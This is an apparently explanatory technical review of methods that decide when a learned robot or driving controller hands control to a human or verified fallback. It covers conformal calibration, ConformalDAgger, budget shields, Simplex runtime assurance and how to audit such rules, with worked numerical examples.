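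If the situations themselves start to change, Prinster and colleagues suggest recalibrating and point to statistical monitors that can detect the change. The guarantee is marginal, like that of conformal risk control.

### Tests on answers, data and molecules

Prinster and colleagues ran three main experiments. The first tested the cautious-first search without a cap on the policy. GPT-3.5-Turbo had answered about 4,850 medical questions, and GPT-4o had split the answers into separate claims. A filter removed claims whose confidence fell below a threshold, and the loss was the fraction of the remaining claims that were false.

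A stricter filter can increase this loss. If an answer contains four claims and the only false one has the highest confidence, keeping all four gives a loss of 25%, but keeping only the most confident gives 100%. For each of 20 targets from 0.5% to 10%, the search kept the average loss at or below the target. It retained at least as many true claims as *Learn then Test* and a more conservative form of conformal risk control, and often many more. GPT-3.5-Turbo also judged which claims were false by comparing them with reference answers, so the results depend on the accuracy of those judgements.

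The second experiment used the cap to control which data a learner collected. A statistical model started with 48 records and chose ten more, preferring those it was most uncertain about. Prinster and colleagues labelled some records as infeasible and set a 20% limit on the risk of choosing them. They used datasets on robot-arm movement, noise from aircraft wings and medical spending. The method kept the violation rate within the limit on all three while prediction error fell.

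In some cases the capped policy even produced a more accurate model than the uncapped one. This may be partly due to the test's design, in which infeasible records had much noisier measurements.

The third experiment imitated the design of biological molecules. A small language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols, and a synthetic test function scored them. Certain pairs of neighbouring symbols made a sequence infeasible, much as a cell may be unable to produce some proteins. Over several rounds of training, the share of infeasible sequences rose to more than 80% without the cap but stayed near the chosen limit with it. With limits above 60%, the search also found slightly better sequences than without a cap, probably because it wasted fewer attempts.

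Prinster and colleagues also compared the capped version with a standard method on a two-dimensional search problem, using a limit of 40%. The standard method exceeded the limit at all three settings they tried, whereas the capped version stayed below it with similar or better results.

These experiments show that the cap can control a change in policy across very different tasks. But the tests of the cap used limits of 20% or more, and a violation meant a wasted measurement or a useless sequence. A limit of 1% or less would need far more data on the rare actions that the new policy favours. None of the tests involved a robot whose actions changed its later states.

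### Tracking a change in the expert

When the expert changes, no likelihood ratio known in advance describes the difference. The system has to learn about it from new feedback. *Quantile tracking* does this by adjusting an interval around each prediction. If the learner proposes action a, the interval runs from a − q to a + q. A miss occurs if the expert's action lies outside it. After each comparison, the margin q changes as follows:

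new q = q + γ × (miss − α)

Here "miss" is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, α is the target miss rate and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a miss raises the margin by 0.045 and a hit lowers it by 0.005. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the margin stays level only if about one comparison in ten is a miss.

Suppose the margin is 0.1 and the expert suddenly starts acting 0.3 away from the learner's predictions. Five misses in a row raise the margin to 0.325, which covers the expert's new actions. The learner's predictions are still off by 0.3, but the wider interval shows that they are unreliable.

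The method works without exchangeable data because the margin cannot drift forever. Over T steps, its total change is γ times the difference between the actual number of misses and αT. If no error is larger than B, a margin above B produces only hits and soon shrinks, while a negative margin produces only misses and soon grows. The total change is therefore at most B + γ, which means that the miss rate is within

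(B + γ) / (γT)

of its target. For B = 1 and γ = 0.05, this is 21/T. The miss rate over 1,000 steps is within 2.1 percentage points of 10%, however the expert behaves. Over 100 steps, the guarantee allows a difference of 21 points, so the miss rate could be as high as 31%.

### When feedback is occasional

The basic method needs the expert's action at every step. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) adapts it to intermittent feedback. If the expert responds with probability p, the margin changes by 1/p times the usual amount at steps with feedback and stays the same at steps without it.

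With feedback 10% of the time, the steps are ten times larger than with constant feedback. A miss raises the margin by 0.45 and a hit lowers it by 0.05. The average movement is the same, but the margin fluctuates much more. Zhao and colleagues ran a test on Amazon's share price, with the true price visible 10% of the time. A large step size produced very wide intervals, while smaller steps kept the intervals narrow and coverage close to the 90% target.

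For a constant step size, Zhao and colleagues give a limit of (B + γ/p) / (γT) on the difference between the actual and target miss rates. In the example this is 30/T. They state the limit for every run, but some runs can exceed it. There is a 0.5% chance that no feedback arrives in the first 50 steps. If the margin also starts too narrow, all 50 steps can be misses, which puts the miss rate 90 percentage points above the target, when the limit is 60. The limit is sounder as a claim about the average over the random timing of feedback.

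The derivation also assumes that the timing of feedback is independent of the learner's errors, given the recorded state. A person who steps in because the robot is visibly going wrong breaks this assumption. Misses are then overrepresented in the feedback, which makes the interval wider than necessary. If the person tends to overlook a certain kind of error, the interval may be too narrow.

### ConformalDAgger

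Zhao and colleagues use this interval to decide when a robot should request help. Their method, ConformalDAgger, runs each episode as follows:

1. Set the margins to a small starting value.
2. At each step, the learner proposes an action and the system builds the interval around it.
3. If the interval is larger than a threshold τ, the robot asks the expert to act. Otherwise the learner acts, unless the expert chooses to step in.
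4. Whenever the expert supplies an action, update the margins.
5. After the episode, retrain the learner on the enlarged dataset, as in DAgger.

The simulated version replaces the sharp threshold in step 3 with a probability of asking that rises steeply around τ.

Disagreement among an ensemble's networks cannot alone reveal a change in the expert's behaviour, because networks trained on the old behaviour may all still agree. ConformalDAgger's interval grows after such a change because the system compares its predictions with the expert's new actions during the episode.

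In the simulated test, a robot arm carried a cup to a goal. The test started with ten demonstrations and ran for 15 rounds of operation and retraining, and the expert moved the goal partway through. The expert gave feedback at 20% of steps whether or not the robot asked for it. When the goal moved, the expert's share of steps rose from about 20% to about 60% under ConformalDAgger but stayed near 30% under EnsembleDAgger.

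ConformalDAgger's miss rate peaked at 40% and settled at 20%. EnsembleDAgger's miss rate, with intervals that Zhao and colleagues set at three standard deviations, reached 100% and settled at 40%. ConformalDAgger's final rate was still twice the target that Zhao and colleagues used in their other tests. Its learner also came closer to the expert's new behaviour after retraining. The two methods performed similarly when the expert did not change or when only the robot's starting position changed.

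Zhao and colleagues still chose the threshold τ by trial and error, settling on 0.06 because the robot then asked few questions before the goal moved. At 0.03, both EnsembleDAgger and ConformalDAgger asked for help at 70–80% of steps from the first round. At 0.09, EnsembleDAgger failed to detect the change. ConformalDAgger worked with values from 0.03 to 0.15, but at 0.18 and above it could fail to request help and depend on the expert to step in.

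In a second test, a real seven-joint robot arm had to wipe a marker line off a whiteboard. The expert gave 50 demonstrations of a straight wipe, then switched to a zigzag. Under ConformalDAgger, the robot's requests for help rose to a total of about 35 time steps after the switch, but were much lower when the expert kept to the straight wipe. Requests rose only slightly under SafeDAgger and EnsembleDAgger. After retraining, ConformalDAgger's policy produced a clearer zigzag.

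That comparison used a weak form of EnsembleDAgger. Zhao and colleagues drew three samples from one diffusion policy instead of training separate networks, so the result gives little evidence of how a full ensemble would have performed.

### Coverage is not a limit on failure

ConformalDAgger guarantees how often the interval contains the expert's action over a long run. In the whiteboard test, a straight wipe counted as a miss once the expert preferred a zigzag, but it was harmless. Beside a ditch, an interval that contains the expert's action can be wide enough to contain a fatal one too. The learner acts whenever the interval is smaller than τ, but the method doesn't link τ to a probability of failure.

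Relying on the long run is also a problem because ConformalDAgger resets its margins at the start of each episode, which restarts the count. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real robot runs are finite. With the same B and γ as before, the formula allows the miss rate to differ from its target by 25 percentage points in an episode of 100 steps with feedback at 20% of them.

A designer could track failures instead of misses. Prinster and colleagues describe earlier methods that replace the miss with a general loss and use the update to guide an agent's next decision. Suppose the learner acts when its risk score is below a threshold, with a target failure rate of 1% and a step size of 0.05. Each failure lowers the threshold by 0.0495 and each success raises it by 0.0005. After a failure, the threshold takes 99 successes to return to its previous value.

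This rule can keep the long-run failure rate near 1%, but it does so by relaxing the threshold until failures occur. That may be acceptable when a failure is a wrong answer that someone can correct, but for a car, the first sign that the rule has relaxed the threshold too far could be a crash.

### A threshold that follows the remaining budget

A rule can also tighten before a failure if it measures danger directly. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, May 2026) proposes such a rule for simulated driving. The rule is a *shield*, a filter that checks each proposed action before the system executes it.

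Every action has a safety cost, based mainly on how close it brings the car to other vehicles or the edge of the track. The episode has a total cost budget B. At each step, the shield permits a cost of at most

(remaining budget / remaining steps) × g

The factor g lies between 0 and 1 and falls when traffic is dense or its density changes quickly. If the cost of the learner's action exceeds the limit, the shield replaces it with the available action that has the lowest predicted risk.

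With a budget of 10 for 100 steps, the limit starts at 0.1 before the traffic adjustment. After 50 steps, it falls to 2/50 = 0.04 if the car has used 8 units, or rises to 8/50 = 0.16 if the car has used only 2. Since no step can use more than an equal share of the remaining budget, the total never exceeds the budget B, provided that the estimates of how much each action uses are right and an action within the limit is always available.

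Lu and Yi's certificate also depends on the remaining cost budget, but it bounds the probability of exceeding that budget. Tomashevskiy's rule bounds the cost but not the probability of a collision, so a designer would have to measure how often cars collide at a given budget.

Tomashevskiy tested the shield on merging, motorway driving, crossing an intersection and following a racetrack. Each task had four levels of change in traffic and in how nearby vehicles interacted. The learner was the same with and without the shield, and the average collision rate fell from 8.22% to 0.69%. Averaging the four tasks at each level gives these rates:

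| Change in conditions | Learner alone | Learner with shield |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.50% | 0.15% |
| Mild | 7.45% | 0.35% |
| Average | 9.76% | 1.26% |
| High | 8.16% | 1.00% |

The shield greatly reduced collisions at every level of change, but it did not keep the collision rate constant. The shielded car collided roughly seven or eight times as often with average or high change as with no change. In the merging task, its collision rate rose from 0.05% with no change to 1.98% with high change. The unshielded learner's rate with high change was 2.54%, so the shield made little difference there.

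That unshielded result is odd because the same learner had a merging collision rate of 19.92% at the average level. Either the highest level was easier for this task or there were too few runs for a reliable estimate. Tomashevskiy acknowledges that the experiments used few random seeds and short training, and were run only in simulation.

The shield sharply reduced a measure of near-collisions, but in most tests the car's minimum distance from other vehicles or the track's edge also fell. Tomashevskiy interprets this to mean that the shield permits close driving and blocks only dangerous actions, though the measurements do not confirm this.

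The only comparison was with a learner that had no shield. A fixed cost limit might have prevented most of the same collisions, so the results show that filtering actions helped, but not how much of the benefit came from adapting the threshold. The shield also needs a replacement action that stays within the limit. The simulator offers a short list of actions to choose from, but a real car already too close to the vehicle ahead may have no acceptable action left.

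## Handing over while the fallback can still recover

A rule can detect danger correctly and still fail by handing over to the fallback too late. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no driver could stop it in time.

The *recoverable set* contains the states from which the fallback avoids failure with a required probability, such as 99%. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines it without probabilities, as a set of acceptable states that the system never leaves while the fallback is in control. Either way, the set depends on the fallback, since a computer that brakes within a tenth of a second can recover from states that a person cannot.

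The decision rule has to check the next state as well as the current one, because the system will have moved by the time the rule can intervene again. The learner may act only if its action leads to a state that is still recoverable.

If the predictions are exact and the required probability is 99%, the fallback always takes over in a state from which it fails at most 1% of the time. If it then keeps control until the end, the failure probability for the whole episode is also at most 1%, however many steps the learner took. If the learner can regain control, each later handover adds risk. A designer who allows five handovers can keep the total within 1% by limiting each one to 0.2%.

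### The latest safe moment for a car

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stopped lorry. A person needs 1.5 seconds to react, during which the car keeps its speed, and then brakes at 6 m/s². With speed v, reaction time t and braking rate a, the distance needed is

vt + v²/(2a) = 30 + 33.3 = 63.3 m

If the learner makes ten decisions a second, the car moves 2 metres per step. Suppose the lorry comes into view 100 metres ahead. After 1.8 seconds it is 64 metres away, and one more step would reduce that to 62 metres. The rule therefore has to alert the person within 1.8 seconds.

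The rule also has to take into account the action the learner proposes. At 66 metres, keeping the same speed leads to a recoverable state 64 metres from the lorry. Accelerating at 3 m/s² leads to almost the same distance, but at 20.3 m/s the person would need 64.8 metres to stop, so the rule has to reject that action.

The boundary moves a long way when the conditions or the fallback change:

| Fallback and conditions | Distance needed |
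|---|---|
| Person, dry road, 20 m/s | 63 m |
| Automatic brake with a 0.1-second delay, dry road, 20 m/s | 35 m |
| Person, wet road that halves the braking rate, 20 m/s | 97 m |
| Person, dry road, 30 m/s | 120 m |

Suppose the measured distance to the lorry has a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 1.5 metres. Keeping the risk to 1% requires a margin of 2.33 × 1.5 = 3.5 metres, which moves the boundary to about 67 metres.

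Variation in reaction time can matter much more. A standard deviation of 0.4 seconds adds 8 metres of uncertainty. Independent errors combine to √(1.5² + 8²) = 8.1 metres, so the margin becomes 19 metres and the boundary 82 metres. The rule then has to alert the person after only 0.8 seconds. Even this may be too late for a distracted driver, who needs 113 metres if they take four seconds to react.

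### A verified controller in reserve

*Runtime assurance* systems monitor an unverified controller and override it when necessary. In one common form, the *Simplex architecture*, a decision module lets the unverified controller act but switches to a verified fallback while the fallback can still recover. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee depends on the fallback and the decision module working correctly. Because the learner's behavior doesn't affect the guarantee, the designer can retrain the learner without verifying the system again.

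Hobbs and colleagues describe a system of this kind that protects human pilots. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness while turning an F-16 at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system repeatedly projects the path of that recovery manoeuvre and starts the manoeuvre when the path would come within a set buffer of the terrain.

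The designers also had to keep the system from intervening too early. One pilot said a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and began to recover when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it started less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, because an alert pilot would already have acted.

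### Computing the boundary

A designer can compute the recoverable set in advance or simulate the fallback's recovery while the system runs. The simulation has to end in a state known to be safe, such as a standstill for a car or a holding circle for an aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues note that simulation works better in changing surroundings, but that longer predictions are more sensitive to noise.

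*Reachability analysis* starts from a set of states and computes a larger set containing every state the system could reach within a given time, under stated assumptions. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) does this over short periods while a vehicle is driving. It assumes that an opposing vehicle keeps its speed and direction, so a sudden turn by that vehicle could invalidate the result.

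In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) do most of the work at design time. Their wheeled robot must stay within one metre of a planned path, and the fallback is a simple path-following controller. The state is the robot's distance from the path and its heading error.

1. Find a small region around the path in which the fallback provably brings the robot back to it.
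2. Divide all possible states into cells. For each cell and each range of path curvature, compute a set that contains every route the robot could take under the fallback in the next 3.5 seconds.
3. Mark the cell as recoverable if all these routes stay within one metre of the path and reach the small region. Otherwise, split the cell and try again, up to a fixed number of splits.
4. While the robot is driving, estimate the curvature of the path ahead. Let the learner act only if the predicted state is in a cell that is recoverable for every curvature in the estimated range.

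Unlike a doubt threshold, this calculation accounts for how quickly the fallback can correct an error. A learner with plenty of data from fast and slow driving may have equally low doubt at 20 and 30 m/s, even though a human driver needs almost twice the distance to stop at the higher speed.

The check took 0.028 milliseconds on average, but the preparation took about 100 minutes for each version of the fallback, with only two state variables. If each additional variable multiplied the number of cells by ten, four more would raise the preparation time to nearly two years. Hobbs and colleagues note that such methods may find only a small part of the true recoverable set in complex systems, which would reduce the learner's share of control unnecessarily. A policy that drives from camera images also needs a separate system to estimate the state.

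### When the model is wrong

Jäger and colleagues first tested the rule in a simulation that used the same equations as the reachability analysis. They reversed the unverified controller's steering for three seconds in each of 4,000 runs. Looking one step (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough to keep the robot within 0.982 metres of the path.

The same look-ahead failed in a more detailed simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise, and failed badly on the real robot. This table combines the robot tests on three circular paths, which used two versions of the fallback separately and together.

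| Look-ahead | Largest deviation in the detailed simulation | Largest deviation on the robot | Interventions on the robot | Violations of the one-metre limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 3.28 m | 11.44 m | 48 | 27 |
| 0.25 s | 1.22 m | 2.31 m | 58 | 36 |
| 0.5 s | 0.81 m | 1.11 m | 129 | 3 |
| 0.75 s | 0.47 m | 0.68 m | 70 | 0 |

Jäger and colleagues attribute the need for a longer look-ahead to effects missing from their model and suggest adding wheel slip, motor delay and limits on acceleration. The longer look-ahead worked in practice, but they chose it by trial and error, so the proof does not cover the robot's real behaviour. There were no violations in 70 interventions, but even if the interventions were independent, this result would be consistent with a true violation rate of about 4% per intervention.

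A later experiment used the rule with a policy trained by behavioural cloning, on an urban test track with a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds. In three runs, the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of the path, and the fallback intervened about once per run for roughly a second, not counting interventions at the start and end of the track. The policy therefore kept control for most of the drive, but three runs provide little evidence about rare failures.

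### Why switching can cause a failure

Alternating between two stable controllers can make a system unstable. Suppose a system has two errors, x and y. Controller A sets the next x to twice the current y, and the next y to zero. Controller B sets the next y to twice the current x, and the next x to zero. Either controller alone removes both errors within two steps.

If the controllers alternate, starting with A when x is 0 and y is 1, the system moves to x = 2, then y = 4, then x = 8. The error doubles at every step. If each controller instead kept control for at least two steps, the error would disappear.

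People can make this worse. Kelly and colleagues cite earlier work on pilots who set off oscillations by overcorrecting. When an automatic system alters their inputs, pilots often feel they have less control and respond more strongly, which puts them in conflict with the system.

Switching between fallbacks can also cause violations. In the robot tests with a look-ahead of 0.5 seconds, all three violations happened when the rule could choose between two fallbacks. Jäger and colleagues trace them to a switch to the faster fallback during recovery. The two fallbacks had no violations in 86 interventions when used separately.

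### When to return control

If the same threshold governs taking and returning control, small fluctuations around it can switch control many times a second. Hobbs and colleagues note that such *chatter* can wear out motors and make a ride unpleasant. A stricter threshold for returning control prevents small fluctuations from causing chatter. The aircraft's ground-avoidance system, for example, keeps control until the aircraft is on a collision-free course.

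Jäger and colleagues return control once the robot is inside the small region where the fallback provably brings it back to the path. They also tried requiring it to be further inside, but this had no consistent effect on how far the robot strayed.

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses a minimum holding time instead, so that the system can stabilise under the fallback before the learner resumes control. This minimum should apply only to the fallback, because making the learner keep control for a fixed time could block an urgent takeover.

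Both measures reduce the learner's share of control, and how much depends on how quickly the fallback recovers. On the tightest circle, with a look-ahead of 0.75 seconds, interventions averaged 12.7 seconds with one version of Jäger and colleagues' fallback and 2.8 seconds with the other.

### A wrapper that limits the learner's actions

Another way to stop endless switching is to limit how many times the learner can act. Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026), in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, do this for tasks in which a system has to reach a goal and stay there. Their method, CALF-Wrapper, uses the learner's *critic*, a network that estimates the total future reward from each state. Reinforcement learning often produces a critic along with the policy. The wrapper works as follows:

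1. Store the critic's value for the starting state as a reference.
2. If the system is at the goal, let the fallback act.
3. Otherwise, let the learner act if the critic's current value is above the reference by at least a fixed amount ν. Then raise the reference to the current value.
4. If the value has not risen enough, let the learner act anyway with a probability that shrinks over time. Otherwise, the fallback acts.

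Every learner action under step 3 raises the reference by at least ν. Because the critic's value has an upper limit, the number of these actions is at most that limit minus the reference's starting value, divided by ν. For example, if the starting value is −100, the limit is 0 and ν = 0.5, the learner can take at most 200 such actions. The expected number of random actions in step 4 is also limited, to at most 20 if their probability starts at 1 and falls by 5% per step.

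The learner therefore acts only a finite number of times, after which the fallback has permanent control. Malaniya and colleagues prove that if the fallback, from any starting state, approaches the goal in the long run with probability at least 1 − ε, so does the combined system. The proof requires only that the critic's values have an upper limit, not that they be accurate.

The fallback is assumed to be able to reach the goal eventually from any state, so a handover is never too late for that purpose. An equivalent assumption about avoiding crashes would fail for a car close to a wall at high speed. Malaniya and colleagues state that their method does not detect or prevent collisions or other violations. Their ε limits the probability of never settling at the goal, so a robot could hit something on the way and still count as a success.

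The cap on the learner's actions may also have no effect within a single episode. In the pendulum test, ν was about 0.0155, so a starting value of −100 would allow about 6,450 actions under step 3. An episode lasted only 200 steps.

A second theorem comes closer to a chance constraint. It assumes that the system's expected distance from the goal falls at a known rate under the fallback, along with some conditions on the critic and the random actions. It then gives a limit D on the combined system's expected distance from the goal at any time. The probability of ever being further away than R during T steps is at most

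(T + 1) × D / R

This bound can be very loose. If D were 2 metres, keeping the probability within 5% over 99 steps would require R to be 4,000 metres. These bounds were not calculated in the experiments.

Malaniya and colleagues tested six settings on four simulated tasks, with 100 trials each. The table shows the average total reward and the percentage of trials that ended at the goal for well-trained learners using the paper's recommended setting.

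| Task | Fallback alone | Learner alone | Wrapper | Learner's share under the wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilising a pendulum | −373, 100% | −341, 77% | −203, 100% | 15% |
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | −763, 100% | −625, 92% | −481, 100% | 15% |
| Steering an underwater vehicle | −660, 100% | −539, 100% | −498, 100% | 17% |

The wrapper earned more reward on average than either policy alone, even though the learner took only about one action in six. The wrapper needed no model of the system and made each decision in less than 0.3 milliseconds.

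Letting the learner act more often could leave too little time for the fallback to reach the goal. In the fourth task, a robot could collect a treasure on its way to the goal. Raising the target for the learner's minimum share from 50% to 70% left the average reward at about 34 but cut the percentage of trials that ended at the goal from 98% to 6%.

With poorly trained learners, the recommended setting still led to the goal in every trial. But the underwater vehicle's average reward was −1,889, compared with −660 for the fallback alone. That task gives low rewards in a contaminated zone that the vehicle is supposed to avoid, so the guarantee of reaching the goal did not prevent a much lower total reward along the way.

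## Checking the finished rule and finding its faults

The proofs behind a decision rule depend on conditions that may not hold in use, such as exchangeable data or a fallback that takes over in time. Anyone who has to accept or reject a finished rule should therefore test the learner, the fallback and the rule running together:

1. Before the first episode, write down the failure event, the risk budget and its unit, the number of episodes, and any situations that need their own failure rate.
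2. Freeze the learner, the fallback, the score and the threshold.
3. Run the combined system on fresh episodes, which nobody has used to train the learner or to choose the score or threshold.
4. Count every failure, whoever was in control, and record the fraction of steps the learner took.
5. On separate episodes, leave the learner in control throughout and only record when the rule would have called the fallback.
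6. Report the failure rate, the learner's share, the missed failures and the false alarms together, each with an interval.

Step 5 needs separate episodes because a takeover hides what the learner would have done. If the fallback takes over and the episode goes well, nobody can tell whether the alarm was false. *ReAP* (2026) describes a monitor that recorded alarms without changing what real robots did as they folded cloth, stacked plates and picked up cubes. The average of its detection rate and the fraction of successful runs without an alarm was 0.804. That figure measures only the alarm, since no fallback took over.

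If a failure would be dangerous, step 5 has to run in a simulator. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues used their simulator to save the robot's state at regular points, then tried both continuing and intervening from the same saved state.

*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robot manipulation, defines the intervention rate as the fraction of steps with an active intervention, averaged over episodes. If every intervention hands control to the fallback, the learner's share is one minus that rate. A ten-second episode counts as much as a ten-minute one in this average, so a report should state whether it averages over episodes or over steps. The survey recommends describing the detector and its calibration data alongside the rate, which is highly sensitive to the threshold.

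Starting every episode from a clean state can hide faults that build up over time. The protocol in *Habilis-β* (2026) makes a robot repeat one task, typically for an hour, and resets the surroundings only when necessary. It counts an intervention whenever the robot exceeds a time limit or an operator stops it.

### A worked audit

Suppose a delivery robot works in a warehouse. Any collision counts as a failure, and the risk budget is 0.5% per episode. The designer runs 1,200 episodes of the combined system, plus 400 simulated episodes in which the learner keeps control.

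| Measure | Count | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures of the combined system | 2 of 1,200 episodes | 0.17% | Up to 0.52% |
| Learner's share of steps | Average over 1,200 episodes | 91% | 90.2% to 91.8% |
| Missed failures | 1 of 20 failed episodes | 5% | 0.9% to 24% |
| False alarms | 38 of 380 successful episodes | 10% | 7.4% to 13.4% |

The failure rate has a one-sided upper bound from the binomial distribution. The interval for the learner's share counts each episode as one observation, because steps in the same episode are not independent. It is based on an assumed standard deviation of 15 percentage points between episodes. The last two rows use Wilson intervals, a standard method for proportions.

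The observed failure rate is a third of the 0.5% budget, but the upper bound is slightly above the budget, so the test has not shown that the rule meets it. With one failure instead of two, the bound would have been 0.39% and the rule would have passed.

Another 58 episodes without a failure would also bring the bound down to 0.5%. But a designer who keeps adding episodes until the rule passes is more likely to accept an unsafe one. It is better to plan a large enough test from the start. A rule with a true failure rate of 0.17% has only a 41% chance of passing with 1,200 episodes, because the test allows at most one failure. With 3,000 episodes, the test allows up to eight, and the chance rises to 93%.

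Suppose both failures happened among the 60 episodes that included a narrow passage. The failure rate there is 3.3%, and even its lower 95% bound is about 0.6%, which is above the budget. The other 1,140 episodes had no failures, so their upper bound is 0.26%. The overall failure rate doesn't show this difference, and it depends on the robot's routes. If a new layout put narrow passages in 20% of episodes instead of 5%, the same rule would fail in about 0.67% of all episodes.

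If the risk were the same everywhere, both failures would fall among those 60 episodes only about 0.25% of the time. But a designer who searched 20 separate groups of that size afterwards would have about a 5% chance of finding both failures in one of them, so the plan should name the groups in advance. A sensible decision is to reject the rule, give narrow passages to the fallback, and test the new version on fresh episodes.

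### Baselines that the rule must beat

A rule can easily achieve a low failure rate by rarely using the learner, so the audit needs baselines. Suppose the fallback never fails, the learner alone fails in 5% of episodes, and all episodes are equally long. One baseline is a random mixture, which chooses the learner or the fallback at the start of each episode and keeps it until the end.

| System | Learner's share | Failure rate |
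|---|---|---|
| Always the fallback | 0% | 0% |
| Always the learner | 100% | 5% |
| Random mixture with the same risk as the rule | 3.3% | 0.17% |
| Random mixture with the same share as the rule | 91% | 4.55% |
| The rule | 91% | 0.17% |

The rule does far better than choosing at random in this example. Even if its true failure rate were 0.52%, a random mixture with the same risk would let the learner act on only about 10% of the steps.

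Choosing at random between the learner and the expert can be hard to beat. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) compared 23 methods in 19 simulated environments, including mazes, video games and robot-arm tasks. Their baselines were the expert alone, the learner alone, a fair coin toss between them at each step, and a random rule with a tuned probability of calling the expert. They scored each method by its reward minus a penalty for using the expert, and varied the size of the penalty.

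The tuned random rule beat more sophisticated methods in several environments, and no method came first in more than three of the 19. This is partly because thresholds on a simple confidence score are a limited kind of rule. Rules trained directly on the test tasks, with access to the expert, did substantially better in ten environments. These comparisons use reward, so they do not show which method would best satisfy a limit on failures.

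*MOON* (2026) compared its method's alarms with random ones, using agents that follow written directions through simulated buildings. On one benchmark, 71.2% of the method's alarms occurred in episodes that would have failed, compared with 36.6% of the random alarms. The random figure was about the same as the overall failure rate of 36.2%, so the method's alarms predicted failure better than chance.

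The two pure policies are also useful baselines for physical robots. *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (2026) compares full remote control, help on request and full autonomy on a task in which two robots collect empty bottles and waste paper. One kind of item is harder to collect than the other, so the comparison can show where human help matters.

Using a good detector can still be worse than always using the learner. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated the effect of stopping a robot at each alarm, resetting it and starting again. Stopping a run that would fail saves only its remaining steps, while a false alarm discards a run that would have succeeded and requires another attempt. Even a detector that recognised every failure immediately could raise false alarms in at most 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs before it became worse than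 always using the learner.

Counting time and resets together, one real detector tuned for a 5% false-alarm rate used the equivalent of about a twelfth of a reset more per completed task than never intervening. Standard measures of accuracy and speed favoured the real detectors in 61 of 75 comparisons, but none of 15 comparisons of combined time and resets favoured them over never intervening. This total includes nothing else. If a failure could injure someone, far more false alarms would be worthwhile.

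### Comparing two rules

Suppose rule A gives the learner 90% of the steps and fails in 0.3% of episodes, while rule B gives it 80% and fails in 0.2%. Neither rule is better on both measures. To compare them at equal risk, the designer can adjust both thresholds on calibration data until their estimated failure rates match, then compare the learner's share of steps on fresh episodes. The designer can also match the shares instead and compare the failure rates.

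A quick first comparison is to hand a randomly chosen one in nine of A's episodes entirely to a perfect fallback. This reduces A's share to 80% and its failure rate to 0.27%, which is still higher than B's. Adjusting A's own threshold to make it more cautious might work better than random mixing, so this comparison doesn't prove that B has the better score.

In the simulated electricity network, Zhang ranked unfamiliar episodes by doubt and gave the highest-ranked share to the fallback, then repeated this with larger and larger shares. At each share, he recorded how often the constraint cost exceeded several fixed levels. Plotting these results for two doubt scores would show which one leaves less risk at any given share.

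Equal share is usually easier to test because the designer can measure the share precisely from a modest number of episodes. Failure rates of 0.3% and 0.2% are much harder to tell apart. An 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level would require about 39,000 independent episodes per rule.

Running both systems from the same starting conditions can reduce this number, and it also shows which episodes change. In *Body and Soul*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a robot policy in 200 simulated scenes with and without a supervisor, a vision-language model that checked progress, reworded the instruction if necessary and could briefly take over the arm. Successes rose from 115 to 141. The paired runs show that the supervised system succeeded in 37 of the 85 scenes where the policy alone had failed, but failed in 11 of the scenes where the policy alone had succeeded.

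### Confident errors and chance agreement

The failures in narrow passages could be confident errors in bottleneck states, where doubt is low because the learner has been there many times. A sign of this is a cluster of failures with doubt no higher than in ordinary episodes. Lowering the doubt threshold would then take control from the learner mainly in other places. A better remedy is to add a second test that measures the danger directly, for example by checking the clearance on each side.

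A robot can also be confidently wrong about what it should be doing. Shen and colleagues examined 193 failures of their policy and estimated that it chose the wrong target in 24% of all failures. When asked for a tool to peel a cucumber, for example, it picked up a knife and left the peeler in the drawer. A score based on smoothness or spread may not detect a precise movement towards the wrong object. Their supervisor instead compares the robot's progress with the instruction.

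Agreement with the expert can be a coincidence. In *Auditability Is Not One Property*, Liu (2026) studied agents trained separately to balance a pole by pushing a cart left or right. Two of them chose the same action in 51.38% of 10,000 fresh states. Always predicting each agent's most common action would have been correct in 51.32% of them, so the agreement was no better than chance.

If a discrepancy rule treated one of these agents as the learner and the other as the expert, it would let the learner act about half the time. Agreement close to the rate that the most common action alone would produce is the sign of this fault, so the auditor should calculate that rate first. A limit on doubt can then exclude many of the chance agreements in unfamiliar states.

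### Tuned thresholds and scarce failures

Choosing the threshold on the test data usually makes a detector's measured performance better than its performance on new data. Römer and colleagues tried window lengths from 1 to 50 and three types of threshold for their failure detector, then kept the combination that scored best across the five tasks on which they reported results. They tuned the competing methods in the same way, which makes the ranking fairer, but all the methods may do worse on a new task.

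If a rule's failure rate or false-alarm rate rises on fresh episodes, the remedy is to keep three separate sets of data: one for training, one for setting the threshold and one for a single final test. If the designer changes the rule after seeing the final result, the next test needs new episodes.

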